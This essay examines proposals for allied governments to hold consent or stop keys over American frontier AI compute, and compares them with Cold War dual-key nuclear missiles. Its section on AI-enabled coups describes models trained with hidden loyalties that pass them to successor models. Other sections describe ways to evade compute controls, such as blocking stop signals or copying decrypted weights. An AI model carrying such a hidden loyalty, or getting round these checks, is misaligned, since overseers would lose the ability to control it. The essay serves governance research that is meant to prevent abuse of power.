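# Allied governments holding a veto over another country's frontier AI compute

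## What would it mean for allies to hold a key to another country's AI compute?

An allied key over AI compute would give friendly governments partial control over the computing clusters on which a leading country trains and runs its strongest AI. The leading country is in practice the United States, and the allies would be states such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. Depending on the version, the allies would have to approve certain work before the clusters could do it, or they could shut the clusters down. The main purpose is to prevent a power grab, in which a leader, an agency, a military faction or a company illegitimately seizes or entrenches power. No government has adopted such a key. The nearest precedents come from the Cold War, when some American nuclear missiles in Europe could be launched only if two governments acted together. The proposals come from a small literature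 on compute governance, which means applying rules to AI through computing hardware.

### Frontier compute and where it stands

Developers train a modern AI model by passing large amounts of text, images and other data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once. Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced chips on which companies train and run the most capable models. The research institute Epoch AI tracks these sites by satellite and permit records, and its *AI data centers* describes them as "warehouses packed with specialized chips consuming as much power as small cities". Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months.

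Training depends on compute because a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as developers use more computing operations to train it, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Using a model also depends on compute, because every running copy occupies chips and the hardware limits how many copies can run at once and how fast they work. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better models, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025).

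Chips are also the easiest ingredient of AI to control. Someone can carry data, algorithms and weights out of a building on a disk, but a large cluster draws too much power to hide (detectability), its owner can shut a user out of it (excludability), and an inspector can count its chips and measure what they do (quantifiability). Heim and colleagues identify these three properties and add a fourth, that very few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them.

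About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate from customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including every US ally. The American share is rising. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same study. In an older count with a similar result, *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, and the European Union less than 5%. They knew of no major operating cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

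Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they run some of it abroad. A foreign key would therefore mostly go on machines that private American companies own and American law governs. The number of sites is manageable, since the 86 that Epoch AI had mapped worldwide by September 2026 account for an estimated 44% of all AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts only three Chinese sites among the top 60.

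These figures explain why anyone would propose such an unusual arrangement. Allies with so little compute cannot counterbalance a misused American AI by running a comparable one of their own, but they could conceivably have some control over the American machines.

A lock on frontier compute has limits, because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability, and running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. The best models should stay on the largest clusters as long as more compute keeps making models more capable. But a plotter who could manage with last year's model might need only a smaller, unlocked cluster.

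### How AI could remove the need for other people

Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Even dictators face this constraint. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI removes it, because a leader could replace those people with systems that obey one person. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and describes three ways such AI raises the risk of a coup, even in established democracies. A head of state could insist that military and government AI put presidential orders first, which would give an army of machines a single loyalty in place of the many loyalties of human soldiers. The head of an AI company could have a secret loyalty trained into its models,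 which would then pass it on to the models they help to build, until some of them control weapons. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack their way to power.

Compute matters to each of these routes, most clearly to exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, and a workforce of that size would exist only while the data centres were running. Secret loyalties enter during training, so a foreign government that had to approve large training runs would at least have an opportunity to ask for an inspection. The inspectors might still find nothing, since Davidson and colleagues expect such loyalties to be very hard to detect. A key over data centres does least about robots and drones already in service with their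 own chips on board, because by then the leader may not need the data centres.

All of this is reasoning about how a coup could happen, with no completed case to support it. Much depends on whether armies and ministries would hand over so much of their work to AI systems without firm legal limits on whom the systems obey. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between states to rush them into doing so. They also point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, provided the rest of the army stayed out of the way.

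### Consent keys and stop keys

A key holder is a government or other body that must agree before frontier compute can be used, or that can stop its use. The first power comes from a consent key, without which a cluster, or a large job on it, cannot start or continue. The second comes from a stop key, which lets its holder halt a cluster that would otherwise keep running.

The philosopher William MacAskill uses both kinds of key in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sketches a joint project by the United States and eight allies to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The consent key would apply to the model instead of the building. The members would encrypt the model's weights and divide the pieces among themselves, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the members agreed. The stop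 keys would be kill switches for the data centres, within reach of the leadership of every founding member.

A consent key and a stop key differ in what happens when the key holder does nothing. Suppose a US president orders a cluster to run a million copies of a model to break into the US Army's own networks, and Canada holds the key. With a consent key, the job can't start until the Canadian government approves it, even if ministers are asleep, divided or frightened. With a stop key, the job is already running. The Canadian government has to notice it, understand it, decide to act and order a halt before the damage is done, and doing so means openly opposing its most powerful ally.

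Suppose nothing is wrong in Washington, but Canada cannot respond because a cable has been cut or its government has just fallen. If Canada holds a consent key, lawful work stops, and companies and hospitals that rely on the cluster suffer because of a Canadian problem. If it holds a stop key, the work continues as usual. A consent key therefore protects better against a coup in Washington, while a stop key protects better against a careless or absent ally.

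A device is a consent key if the cluster cannot run when the ally sends no message, however the device is wired. A permission that expires every week unless the ally renews it is a consent key, even if the cluster is already running when it lapses. So is a "stop" mechanism that is triggered when a regular signal from the ally stops arriving.

The same test indicates how a leader could defeat each kind of key. With a stop key, the leader only has to keep a message from getting through, by jamming the line or frightening the person who would send it. Defeating a consent key requires forging an approval or finding a way to run the chips without one. That looks harder if the engineering is good, though a leader who physically holds the chips has time to work on it.

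If more than one ally holds a key, the arrangement must also specify how many key holders are needed to authorise an action. Under a threshold rule, any large enough group of key holders can do so, such as any two of three or any six of nine. MacAskill's project has nine founding members, so a two-thirds threshold is six. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any four members could keep them locked by refusing. Under this rule alone, six other members could also unlock the weights without the United States.

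The same number has a very different effect on a stop key. If any single holder can halt the clusters, one mistaken or malicious ally can do so. If six of the nine have to agree, members who abstain help the leader keep the clusters running, even if they don't intend to. The American government would be one of the nine, so it could prevent a halt if just three allies abstained.

Cryptographers know how to build such rules into a machine. In a multisignature scheme, a command takes effect only when enough parties have signed it with their own secret keys. Heim and colleagues suggest that parties could use such a scheme to share control of a "start switch" for large AI jobs. They compare it to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and consider it one of their more speculative ideas.

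### Why look abroad for a key holder

The obvious checks on a president or a chief executive are domestic ones, such as courts, legislatures, inspectors and company boards. Davidson and colleagues focus most of their recommendations on these, but concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. This is called domestic capture, in which those who hold power at home bring the checks on them under their control. A president can dismiss an inspector or have a regulator prosecuted, and a loyal majority in the legislature can outvote the rest. These methods don't work on an official in Tokyo or The Hague, who was appointed by another government and answers to other courts.

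MacAskill's further reason is that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If, hypothetically, one democratic leader in ten wanted to become a dictator, and each leader's character were independent of the others', the chance that a majority of nine leaders wanted to would be below one in a thousand. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because political moods spread between countries and the same AI that tempts one leader will also tempt leaders in neighbouring countries.

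Allies would have their own reason to take the job seriously. According to Forethought, very rapid AI progress might make the leading country so dominant that whoever captured its government could go on to control the rest of the world. On that view, a coup in Washington would threaten allies too, and they would hold the key partly to protect themselves.

An American president cannot dismiss the official in The Hague, but the United States can withdraw protection or trade from the Dutch government, so the official is only partly independent. The key also gives the ally a new power. Heim and colleagues warn that central control over compute invites abuse by the governments and companies that hold it, and this applies to an ally's ministry as much as to an American one.

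### What the idea turns on

Whether an allied key would do any good depends on four questions, and a bad answer to any one of them could sink it.

1. Does the key work physically? A lock on paper does not stop a chip. The hardware or the encryption has to refuse to run without the ally's approval, or has to shut down on the ally's order, while the machines sit in buildings that the leading state's police can enter.
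2. Would allies use it rightly? They would have to refuse when a power grab was under way, probably on incomplete evidence and under heavy pressure, and to agree the rest of the time without asking for favours in return.
3. Is it lawful? An American government would be giving foreign states a say over private property on its own soil, and perhaps over its own military's computers.
4. Can the leading state escape it? It might withdraw from the agreement, seize the clusters, or build new ones without locks. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, so a key that covered every large cluster today would cover a shrinking share of the total unless the new clusters had locks too.

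## What has been proposed, and how would an allied key work?

Proposals for a shared key over AI compute go back at least to February 2024. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe a shared "start switch" based on multisignature cryptography. The switch would cover training runs and large inference jobs, in which a finished model does work for its users. Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as key holders, and they think the scheme may be justified only in extreme circumstances.

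They also see two problems with a shared switch. The first is that it gives enormous power to everyone who can refuse, even though it stops any lone actor from doing something reckless. Governments have granted vetoes with good intentions before, and found that the vetoes blocked the goals they were meant to serve. The second is that a key holder can't judge a job without knowing something about it, and the details may be commercially or militarily sensitive. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might help with statements such as "this run stays below a certain size", but it is much harder to see how anyone would prove mathematically that a job is not part of a coup.

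Engineers and policy researchers have since worked out several ways to build such a key. They differ in what the allies would physically control.

### Chips that run only signed jobs

Suppose any six of nine governments can authorise a job. A company that wants to train a large model writes a file stating which model it will train, on how many chips and for how long, and sends it to all nine. Each government that agrees signs the file with a private key, a secret number that never leaves its vault. The chips hold the nine matching public keys, which can check a signature but can't create one. Each chip counts the valid signatures from different governments and starts work if it finds six. Any change to the file makes the signatures invalid, so the company can't enlarge the job described there after getting approval, but it is harder to make sure that the actual work matches the file.

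In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called a flexHEG. It is a tamper-proof case that holds the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor", and everything going to or from the chip has to pass through that processor. The processor can refuse work that breaks its rules, and one possible rule is that several states must approve large new training runs. If someone breaks into the case, the device wipes its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again.

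To prevent a company from splitting a forbidden job into many small ones, each guarantee processor would attach to its results a signed receipt of how much computation had gone into them, and later processors would add to the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a cruder method, which is to wire chips into small pods with slow links between them, so that training one model across many pods takes too long. Slow links would do little to stop someone who already has a trained model from running many copies of it, because the copies barely need to communicate.

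Receipts also can't show what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the device can't detect whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them. Allied officials would know a job's size, model and owner, but would have to find out its purpose by other means.

Signed jobs are the least developed of the hardware designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades twenty mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Multiparty control of training runs is the only one of the six verification mechanisms graded speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and the open questions include how to manage the keys and what the chips should do when a signatory doesn't answer.

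### Licences that expire

A simpler key requires the allies to keep renewing a general permission to use the chips, without controlling individual jobs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across each chip, and each block would control a small but essential function.

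1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its function switched off.
2. The block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner passes this number to the key holders.
3. If enough key holders agree, they sign the number. The signed number is the licence, and it works only once and only for that block.
4. The block checks the signature, adds a fixed amount to its allowance and switches its function on. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the function stops again.

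A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Petrie would hardwire the public keys into the circuit so that nobody can replace them after manufacture. That would stop a president from deleting the allies' keys, but would also make adding or dropping an ally later awkward.

Petrie calls this an off-switch, although it works as a consent key. Petrie and colleagues chose an expiring licence because they consider it the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and can block a "stop" signal. The operators of a cluster in Texas, for example, could block a signal sent from Ottawa, which is a serious problem for any plan that promises allies a kill switch.

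The key holders also have to decide how much use each licence allows. A licence worth several days of work gives a plotter several days of computing after the allies stop signing. If each licence covered only an hour, the plotter would get much less computing, but a broken cable would then halt the whole cluster. Petrie favours licences worth days of work, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

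An allied veto also depends on how many signatures a renewal requires. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that all the participating powers should have to sign any new rules for the chips. The old rules would expire after, say, three months, but a majority, or even a single power, could extend them, so that no power could make demands by refusing to sign. Extension by a single power would defeat the purpose of an allied key if the United States is a signatory, because a president could then renew the permission without asking anyone. *Resourced Authority* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, locates authority in the key that signs the licences and suggests that a set number of representatives could hold it jointly.

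Ansari puts hardware off-switches in the "research and development" grade, one step above signed jobs. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence lapses falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that uses similar licensing to unlock chip features. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts everyone else who shares the machines. It proposes hardware that can reduce a chip's speed by degrees. A nervous ally might be more willing to slow an American cluster than to shut it down.

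Timing is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such governance features, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, the chips would therefore be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that AI chips already in use would meanwhile keep working outside any such control.

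But the old chips' share of the total would shrink quickly. If sales of computing power keep doubling every nine months, the rate Epoch AI found, and every new chip has a lock, unlocked chips would make up about a quarter of all AI compute after 18 months and about 6% after three years. They would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the locks were introduced.

### Model weights in pieces

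A different kind of key locks the model instead of the chips, as the divided weights in MacAskill's plan would do. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits up the decryption key. For nine governments and a threshold of six, a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where s is the secret decryption key. Each government receives one point on the curve. Six points fix a curve of degree five exactly, so any six governments can work out s. Five points are consistent with every possible value of s, so five governments together learn nothing at all. (The arithmetic uses a finite set of whole numbers, which is what makes this secrecy perfect.)

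The mathematics is old and reliable, but the encryption protects the model only in storage. Using the model requires decrypting it, which puts the full weights in the memory of a working cluster. An operator who copies them from there can run the model without the allies. The scheme also fails if the developer has kept an undivided copy.

The allies could keep their control only if the operator could run the model without ever being able to read it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists several possible methods. Each party could hold a different part of the network, so that the model produces an answer only when all of them take part. The parties could compute jointly on their secret shares, or run the model while still encrypted, though both take far more computation than running it normally. Or the model could run in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that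 even the machine's owner can't read.

Enclaves have had at least one relevant trial, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The UK AI Safety Institute wanted to test a model made by the American company Anthropic on confidential biology questions. With help from the organisation OpenMined, the two sides put the model and the questions in one enclave. The institute never saw the model's weights, Anthropic never saw the questions, and the test took under two hours. A foreign government and an American company had shared technical control over a computation. But this was a single test that both sides wanted, and frontier models are far more demanding. Ansari judged in April 2026 that enclaves on AI chips suited tasks on a single chip, while frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands.

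### Clusters on allied soil

The remaining option is for the host country to use its physical control over the data centre, which needs no new technology. If a cluster is in the Netherlands, the Dutch government can send in the police or have the grid operator cut the power. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern them. The host can use it to shut down the cluster, and the American government can't block that from a distance.

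The key works only on machines in the host country. If half of all frontier compute moved to allied countries, a president who lost access to that half would still have the other half. Reaching even half would take an enormous building programme, since most of the world's AI compute is now in the United States.

Spreading clusters across countries also has drawbacks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed, and adds that scattered sites are harder to secure and monitor. The slowdown may be shrinking. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

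### MacAskill's plan for a joint project

The hardware researchers mostly leave open who should hold the keys, and when they discuss it they tend to have rival powers in mind. Aarne and Petrie, for example, see a mutual veto as a way for states that are falling behind to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. Little has been written about keys for allies, and much of that appears as a few paragraphs in longer works.

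The most concrete plan is MacAskill's proposal for a joint project, which Forethought published in January 2026. He calls it work in progress, doesn't plan to continue this line of research, and is sure that many of the details are wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

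Countries' votes would be based on their shareholdings. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

| Action | What it takes | Could the US do it alone? | Who could block it? |
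|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half of the votes | Yes | The US |
| Major decision, such as deploying a model | Two-thirds of the votes, plus six of nine founders | No | The US, or any four founders |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | No | Any four founders |
| Halting the data centres | A kill switch, which every founder's leadership can reach | Yes | Nobody, if the switches work |

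The last row assumes that one founder can use a kill switch without the others. MacAskill seems to intend this, although he doesn't say so explicitly. He also proposes dividing the weights only if this is technically feasible.

Major decisions need a two-thirds vote. Countries other than the United States hold 48% in total, so no major decision can pass if the United States opposes it. The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point above the threshold. If those eight allies split their 15% evenly and one voted no, the remaining founders would have about 65% and would need votes from countries outside the founding group.

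The shares that companies buy could upset this balance. MacAskill doesn't say whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If they don't count, and companies buy 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two-thirds, and could win the vote on any major decision by itself. The allies would then have to rely on the separate rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

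The draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out that rule, along with the kill switches and the divided weights. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. It still keeps half of the compute outside the United States. It also makes the limits on the AI's instructions a major decision, and says these limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person. Allies that signed this draft could shut down the clusters on their own soil, but they would have no key to the American half.

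MacAskill himself doubts that the United States would accept kill switches on its data centres. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and have the right to destroy its own. If ownership matched the founders' shares in the project, the eight allies together could destroy only 15% of the chips.

### Why the United States might agree

MacAskill suggests several inducements for Washington. Allies would share the cost, which matters if the largest training run costs a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The project could draw on foreign researchers, and on Americans who would hesitate to work for a purely national programme. Allied suppliers could promise the project first claim on advanced chips, or even refuse to sell the best chips to anyone else. Americans who worry about their own government might welcome the extra checks.

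He also lists threats the allies could make. They could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, or supply China instead. They could build a rival system together, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. At the extreme, some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

MacAskill admits that much of this looks far-fetched today. He thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed that AI was about to improve explosively and leave them powerless, but he considers it more likely that American leaders will not expect this. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would concede little and still control the vast majority of what happens. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the keys. A president would give up little by sharing votes on ordinary business, but the divided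 weights and the kill switches would constrain a president who wanted to misuse the project.

The model for the plan is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped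 the American share at 40%.

MacAskill finds Intelsat encouraging because the United States could have built the system alone and chose not to, without much pressure from anyone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. Intelsat is a weaker precedent for control, because the allies' formal power was to vote on how to run a mostly commercial service, and armed forces set up their own satellite systems. If the American military set up its own AI computers in the same way, the allies' keys would not cover some of the computers that matter most in a coup.

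### Consultation without a key

Belfield expects a joint project to give allies much less. His paper, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier AI in partnership. He considers decisions by consensus, by simple majority and by votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of these risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thinks it more likely that Washington would make the decisions and notify or consult its partners, who would have no explicit decision rights. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

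Belfield still believes that such a project would be harder to misuse than a purely American one. The partners would have to know when a large training run was starting, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, so a president would find it harder to begin one in secret. Partners who disliked what they saw could object and withdraw their money, researchers and chip supplies.

The partnership Belfield expects is more likely to happen than MacAskill's plan. An American government that wants allied money and chips can offer early access to the technology in return, and it has little reason to add a switch that could be used against it. Allies have some leverage because they could build a joint system without the United States, but Belfield calls that very much a second-best option and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection to pursue it.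 The partnership would give allies earlier warning of a power grab but no way to halt the clusters, since withdrawing chip supplies would slow the next cluster but leave the existing ones running.

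## What did allies control under the dual-key missile arrangements?

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States placed 105 nuclear missiles in three allied countries: 60 Thors in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. They were under dual-key control, which meant that both governments had to act before a weapon would work. The host government could refuse a launch from its own territory. It could not make the Americans leave the missiles there, and it had no say over the rest of the American arsenal. The Thors and Jupiters carried about 0.4% of the more than 25,000 warheads the United States held in 1962.

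### Sixty Thors in Britain

The United States needed British airfields because a Thor could fly only about 1,500 nautical miles, too short to reach the Soviet Union from American soil, and the intercontinental missiles that would replace it were not ready. The need became urgent in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The US Air Force had planned on 120 Thors, with its own squadrons operating half of them, but it gave up those squadrons that month because of political opposition in Britain. Even temporary American crews were an embarrassment. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1958) records President Eisenhower's promise to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that American officials would try not to mention that Americans might man the first missiles.

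Britain and the United States concluded their missile agreement on 22 February 1958. Clause 7 makes any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments" (FCDO 1958). They were to decide in light of the circumstances and their duty to defend each other under the NATO treaty. Two days later, the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament that a launch would need a "joint positive decision" (Hansard 1958). Britain therefore held a consent key, meaning that under the agreement the missiles could not be launched unless London actively agreed.

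The McMahon Act, a 1946 American law, kept nuclear warheads in US custody even when an ally owned the missile. Harrington Museum's *THOR IN THE UNITED KINGDOM*, a history from one of the former launch sites, quotes Macmillan telling Parliament in April 1957 that the rockets would belong to Britain and only British personnel could fire them, but that the Americans would have "negative control" through the warhead.

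American custody of the warheads caused a practical problem, because the missiles stood on 20 airfields between Yorkshire and Suffolk. If the Americans had kept all the warheads at one base, Lakenheath, the Royal Air Force (RAF) would have needed up to 57 hours to make the missiles ready. The Americans instead let the warheads go to the launch sites and assigned one of their own officers to each RAF launch crew, which cut the time to 15 minutes.

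The prime minister's coded launch order would have gone through RAF Bomber Command to the British crew, and the president's would have gone through an American headquarters in the same town to the American officer. The RAF's key started the missile and the American's key armed the warhead. According to the Harrington Museum, the countdown could not reach launch until the American officer had turned the second key.

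### What the RAF knew about its own missiles

The first Thor missile arrived in August 1958. Nine months later the RAF still could not have launched one by itself, according to Swihart's *Operational Status of THORS* (1959), a State Department official's record of a briefing at the Pentagon. The British had no warheads, or even dummy warheads for practice. They lacked up-to-date firing manuals and the latest American survey of the launch sites, and their officers had no overall picture of what their own men had been trained to do. Everyone at the briefing agreed that a missile could be launched with help from American personnel and the manufacturer's staff.

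After the meeting, an American general told Swihart that British regulations did not allow nuclear warheads on British roads, so in a strict sense the missiles could hardly ever be ready for war. The visitors had avoided raising this, and another general said the RAF was trying to keep it from the prime minister. The senior British officer planned to recommend a public statement that would give an "optimistic impression". Sandys wanted to make an announcement in July, and on 22 July the RAF declared eight more squadrons operational.

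None of this weakened Britain's power to refuse, since a crew that can't launch a missile can't launch one against its government's wishes. But it raises doubt about how well a key holder can judge what it is approving. Macmillan shared the decision over 60 hydrogen bombs while his own air force reportedly hid a basic fact about them, and the air force itself relied on the Americans for the technical details. An allied minister with a key to an American cluster would also have to rely on others, probably the company that runs it, to learn what a job was for.

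### October 1962 and the end of Thor

The arrangement came under real strain only during the Cuban missile crisis. The American command responsible for nuclear bombers and missiles went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, on 24 October 1962. RAF Bomber Command waited until 27 October and then moved only to the equivalent of DEFCON 3. For several days, the British crew and the American officer at the same launcher were on different levels of alert. Bomber Command also raised the number of missiles that could fire within 15 minutes to 59, from the usual level of between 45 and 50, without changing its formal alert level.

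Neither government asked the other to launch, so nobody learned whether both would have turned their keys. The episode shows that two allies can share control of a weapon and still disagree about how close they are to war. When both must consent, such a disagreement delays action. Delay would be useful for stopping a coup, although it was a drawback for people who wanted the missiles to deter a surprise attack.

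The United States ended the Thor missile deployment by withdrawing its support, leaving Britain's control of its key unchanged. Under the agreement, the US Air Force paid for the missiles' upkeep for five years, and all their spare parts came from the United States. On 1 May 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the British that support would stop after 31 October 1964. Britain would then have had to maintain the ageing missiles at its own expense, and decided to retire them instead. The last squadrons stood down in August 1963.

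### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The Jupiter was a similar missile with the same warhead, and the United States struggled to find countries willing to host it. President de Gaulle refused to have Jupiters in France. Italy and Turkey accepted them, mostly because the missiles tied the United States to their defence. During the Cuban crisis, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said the Turks felt that the Americans were there as long as the missiles were.

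Italian crews operated the 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy, and American personnel controlled the arming of the warheads. In Turkey, Americans did both jobs for most of the deployment, and handed the first three missiles to the Turkish air force only in late October 1962. Formally, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, could launch only with the consent of both governments (Seydi 2010, *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*). But until that handover, the Americans could launch the missiles in Turkey without the help of a Turkish crew, so Turkey's veto depended on the Americans keeping their word.

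President Kennedy was not willing to rely on standing orders alone for the American half of the dual-key arrangement. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* includes his conversations from October 1962. Kennedy feared that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might hit the Jupiter missiles in return, and that the men at the launch sites would take this for the start of a general war and fire. The military chiefs replied that standing orders already forbade a launch without the president's authorisation, but Kennedy insisted on a new order. That order, sent on 22 October, required the American custodians in Italy and Turkey to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without his authorisation.

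Kennedy also wanted a lock that did not depend on a custodian standing firm. In 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases had found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and very lightly guarded. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. A weapon fitted with one will not arm until someone enters a code that Washington releases. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Fitting the locks delayed the supply of nuclear weapons to Turkey, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents.

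The shared start switch that Heim and colleagues suggest resembles these locks in its engineering, but the locks had the opposite political effect. They stopped allies from using the weapons without codes held by Washington, and no American crew ever needed a code from Rome or Ankara.

### How the Jupiters left

On 27 October 1962 Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador and settled the Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union would take its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade the island and would withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months. They did not discuss the Jupiters in Italy, but those had to go as well to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that only nine American officials knew of the bargain,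 and the vice president was not among them.

Washington believed it needed the hosts' agreement. A senior State Department official who knew nothing of the deal warned on 9 November that removing the missiles without Italian and Turkish consent would look like a breach of existing agreements. The administration therefore sought their consent while hiding the reason for asking.

McNamara met the Italian and Turkish defence ministers in Paris in mid-December, about seven weeks after the promise to Moscow, and proposed dismantling the Jupiters by 1 April. According to the State Department's *Telegram from the Department of State to the Embassy in Turkey* (1962), he argued that the missiles were obsolete and had been an inviting target during the crisis, so the alliance should replace them with Polaris missiles on submarines. These reasons were true, so they worked well as cover for the promise.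 Italy's minister, Giulio Andreotti, did not seem much troubled. Turkey's, İlhami Sancar, warned against leaving his country in "a condition of aloneness".

Many Italians guessed that there had been a deal with the Soviets. When Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani raised the possibility in Washington in January 1963, both Kennedy and McNamara denied it. The Italian president was annoyed that his government had waited three months to hear of a decision made during the crisis. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, found that almost everyone he spoke to in Rome suspected a trade, and some pointed to the 1 April deadline as a clue. American officials did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989.

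Turkey and Italy both tried to keep a key when Polaris submarines replaced the Jupiter missiles they hosted. Turkish ministers asked for Turkish crews on the submarines, and an Italian government review suggested still requiring both governments' consent to use the weapons. The United States turned down the Turkish request and offered the two countries a part in choosing the Polaris missiles' targets. The final arrangement gave neither country a key to the missiles.

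Turkey received concessions for its agreement. Its foreign minister told the Americans that the military had the "final word", and the generals were in no hurry. American officials feared that planned cuts in military aid would make the generals stall, so the White House raised the amount it was prepared to discuss for the following year from $120 million to $150 million. It also promised earlier delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir. The generals gained these concessions because they could delay the dismantling, not because they held a launch key.

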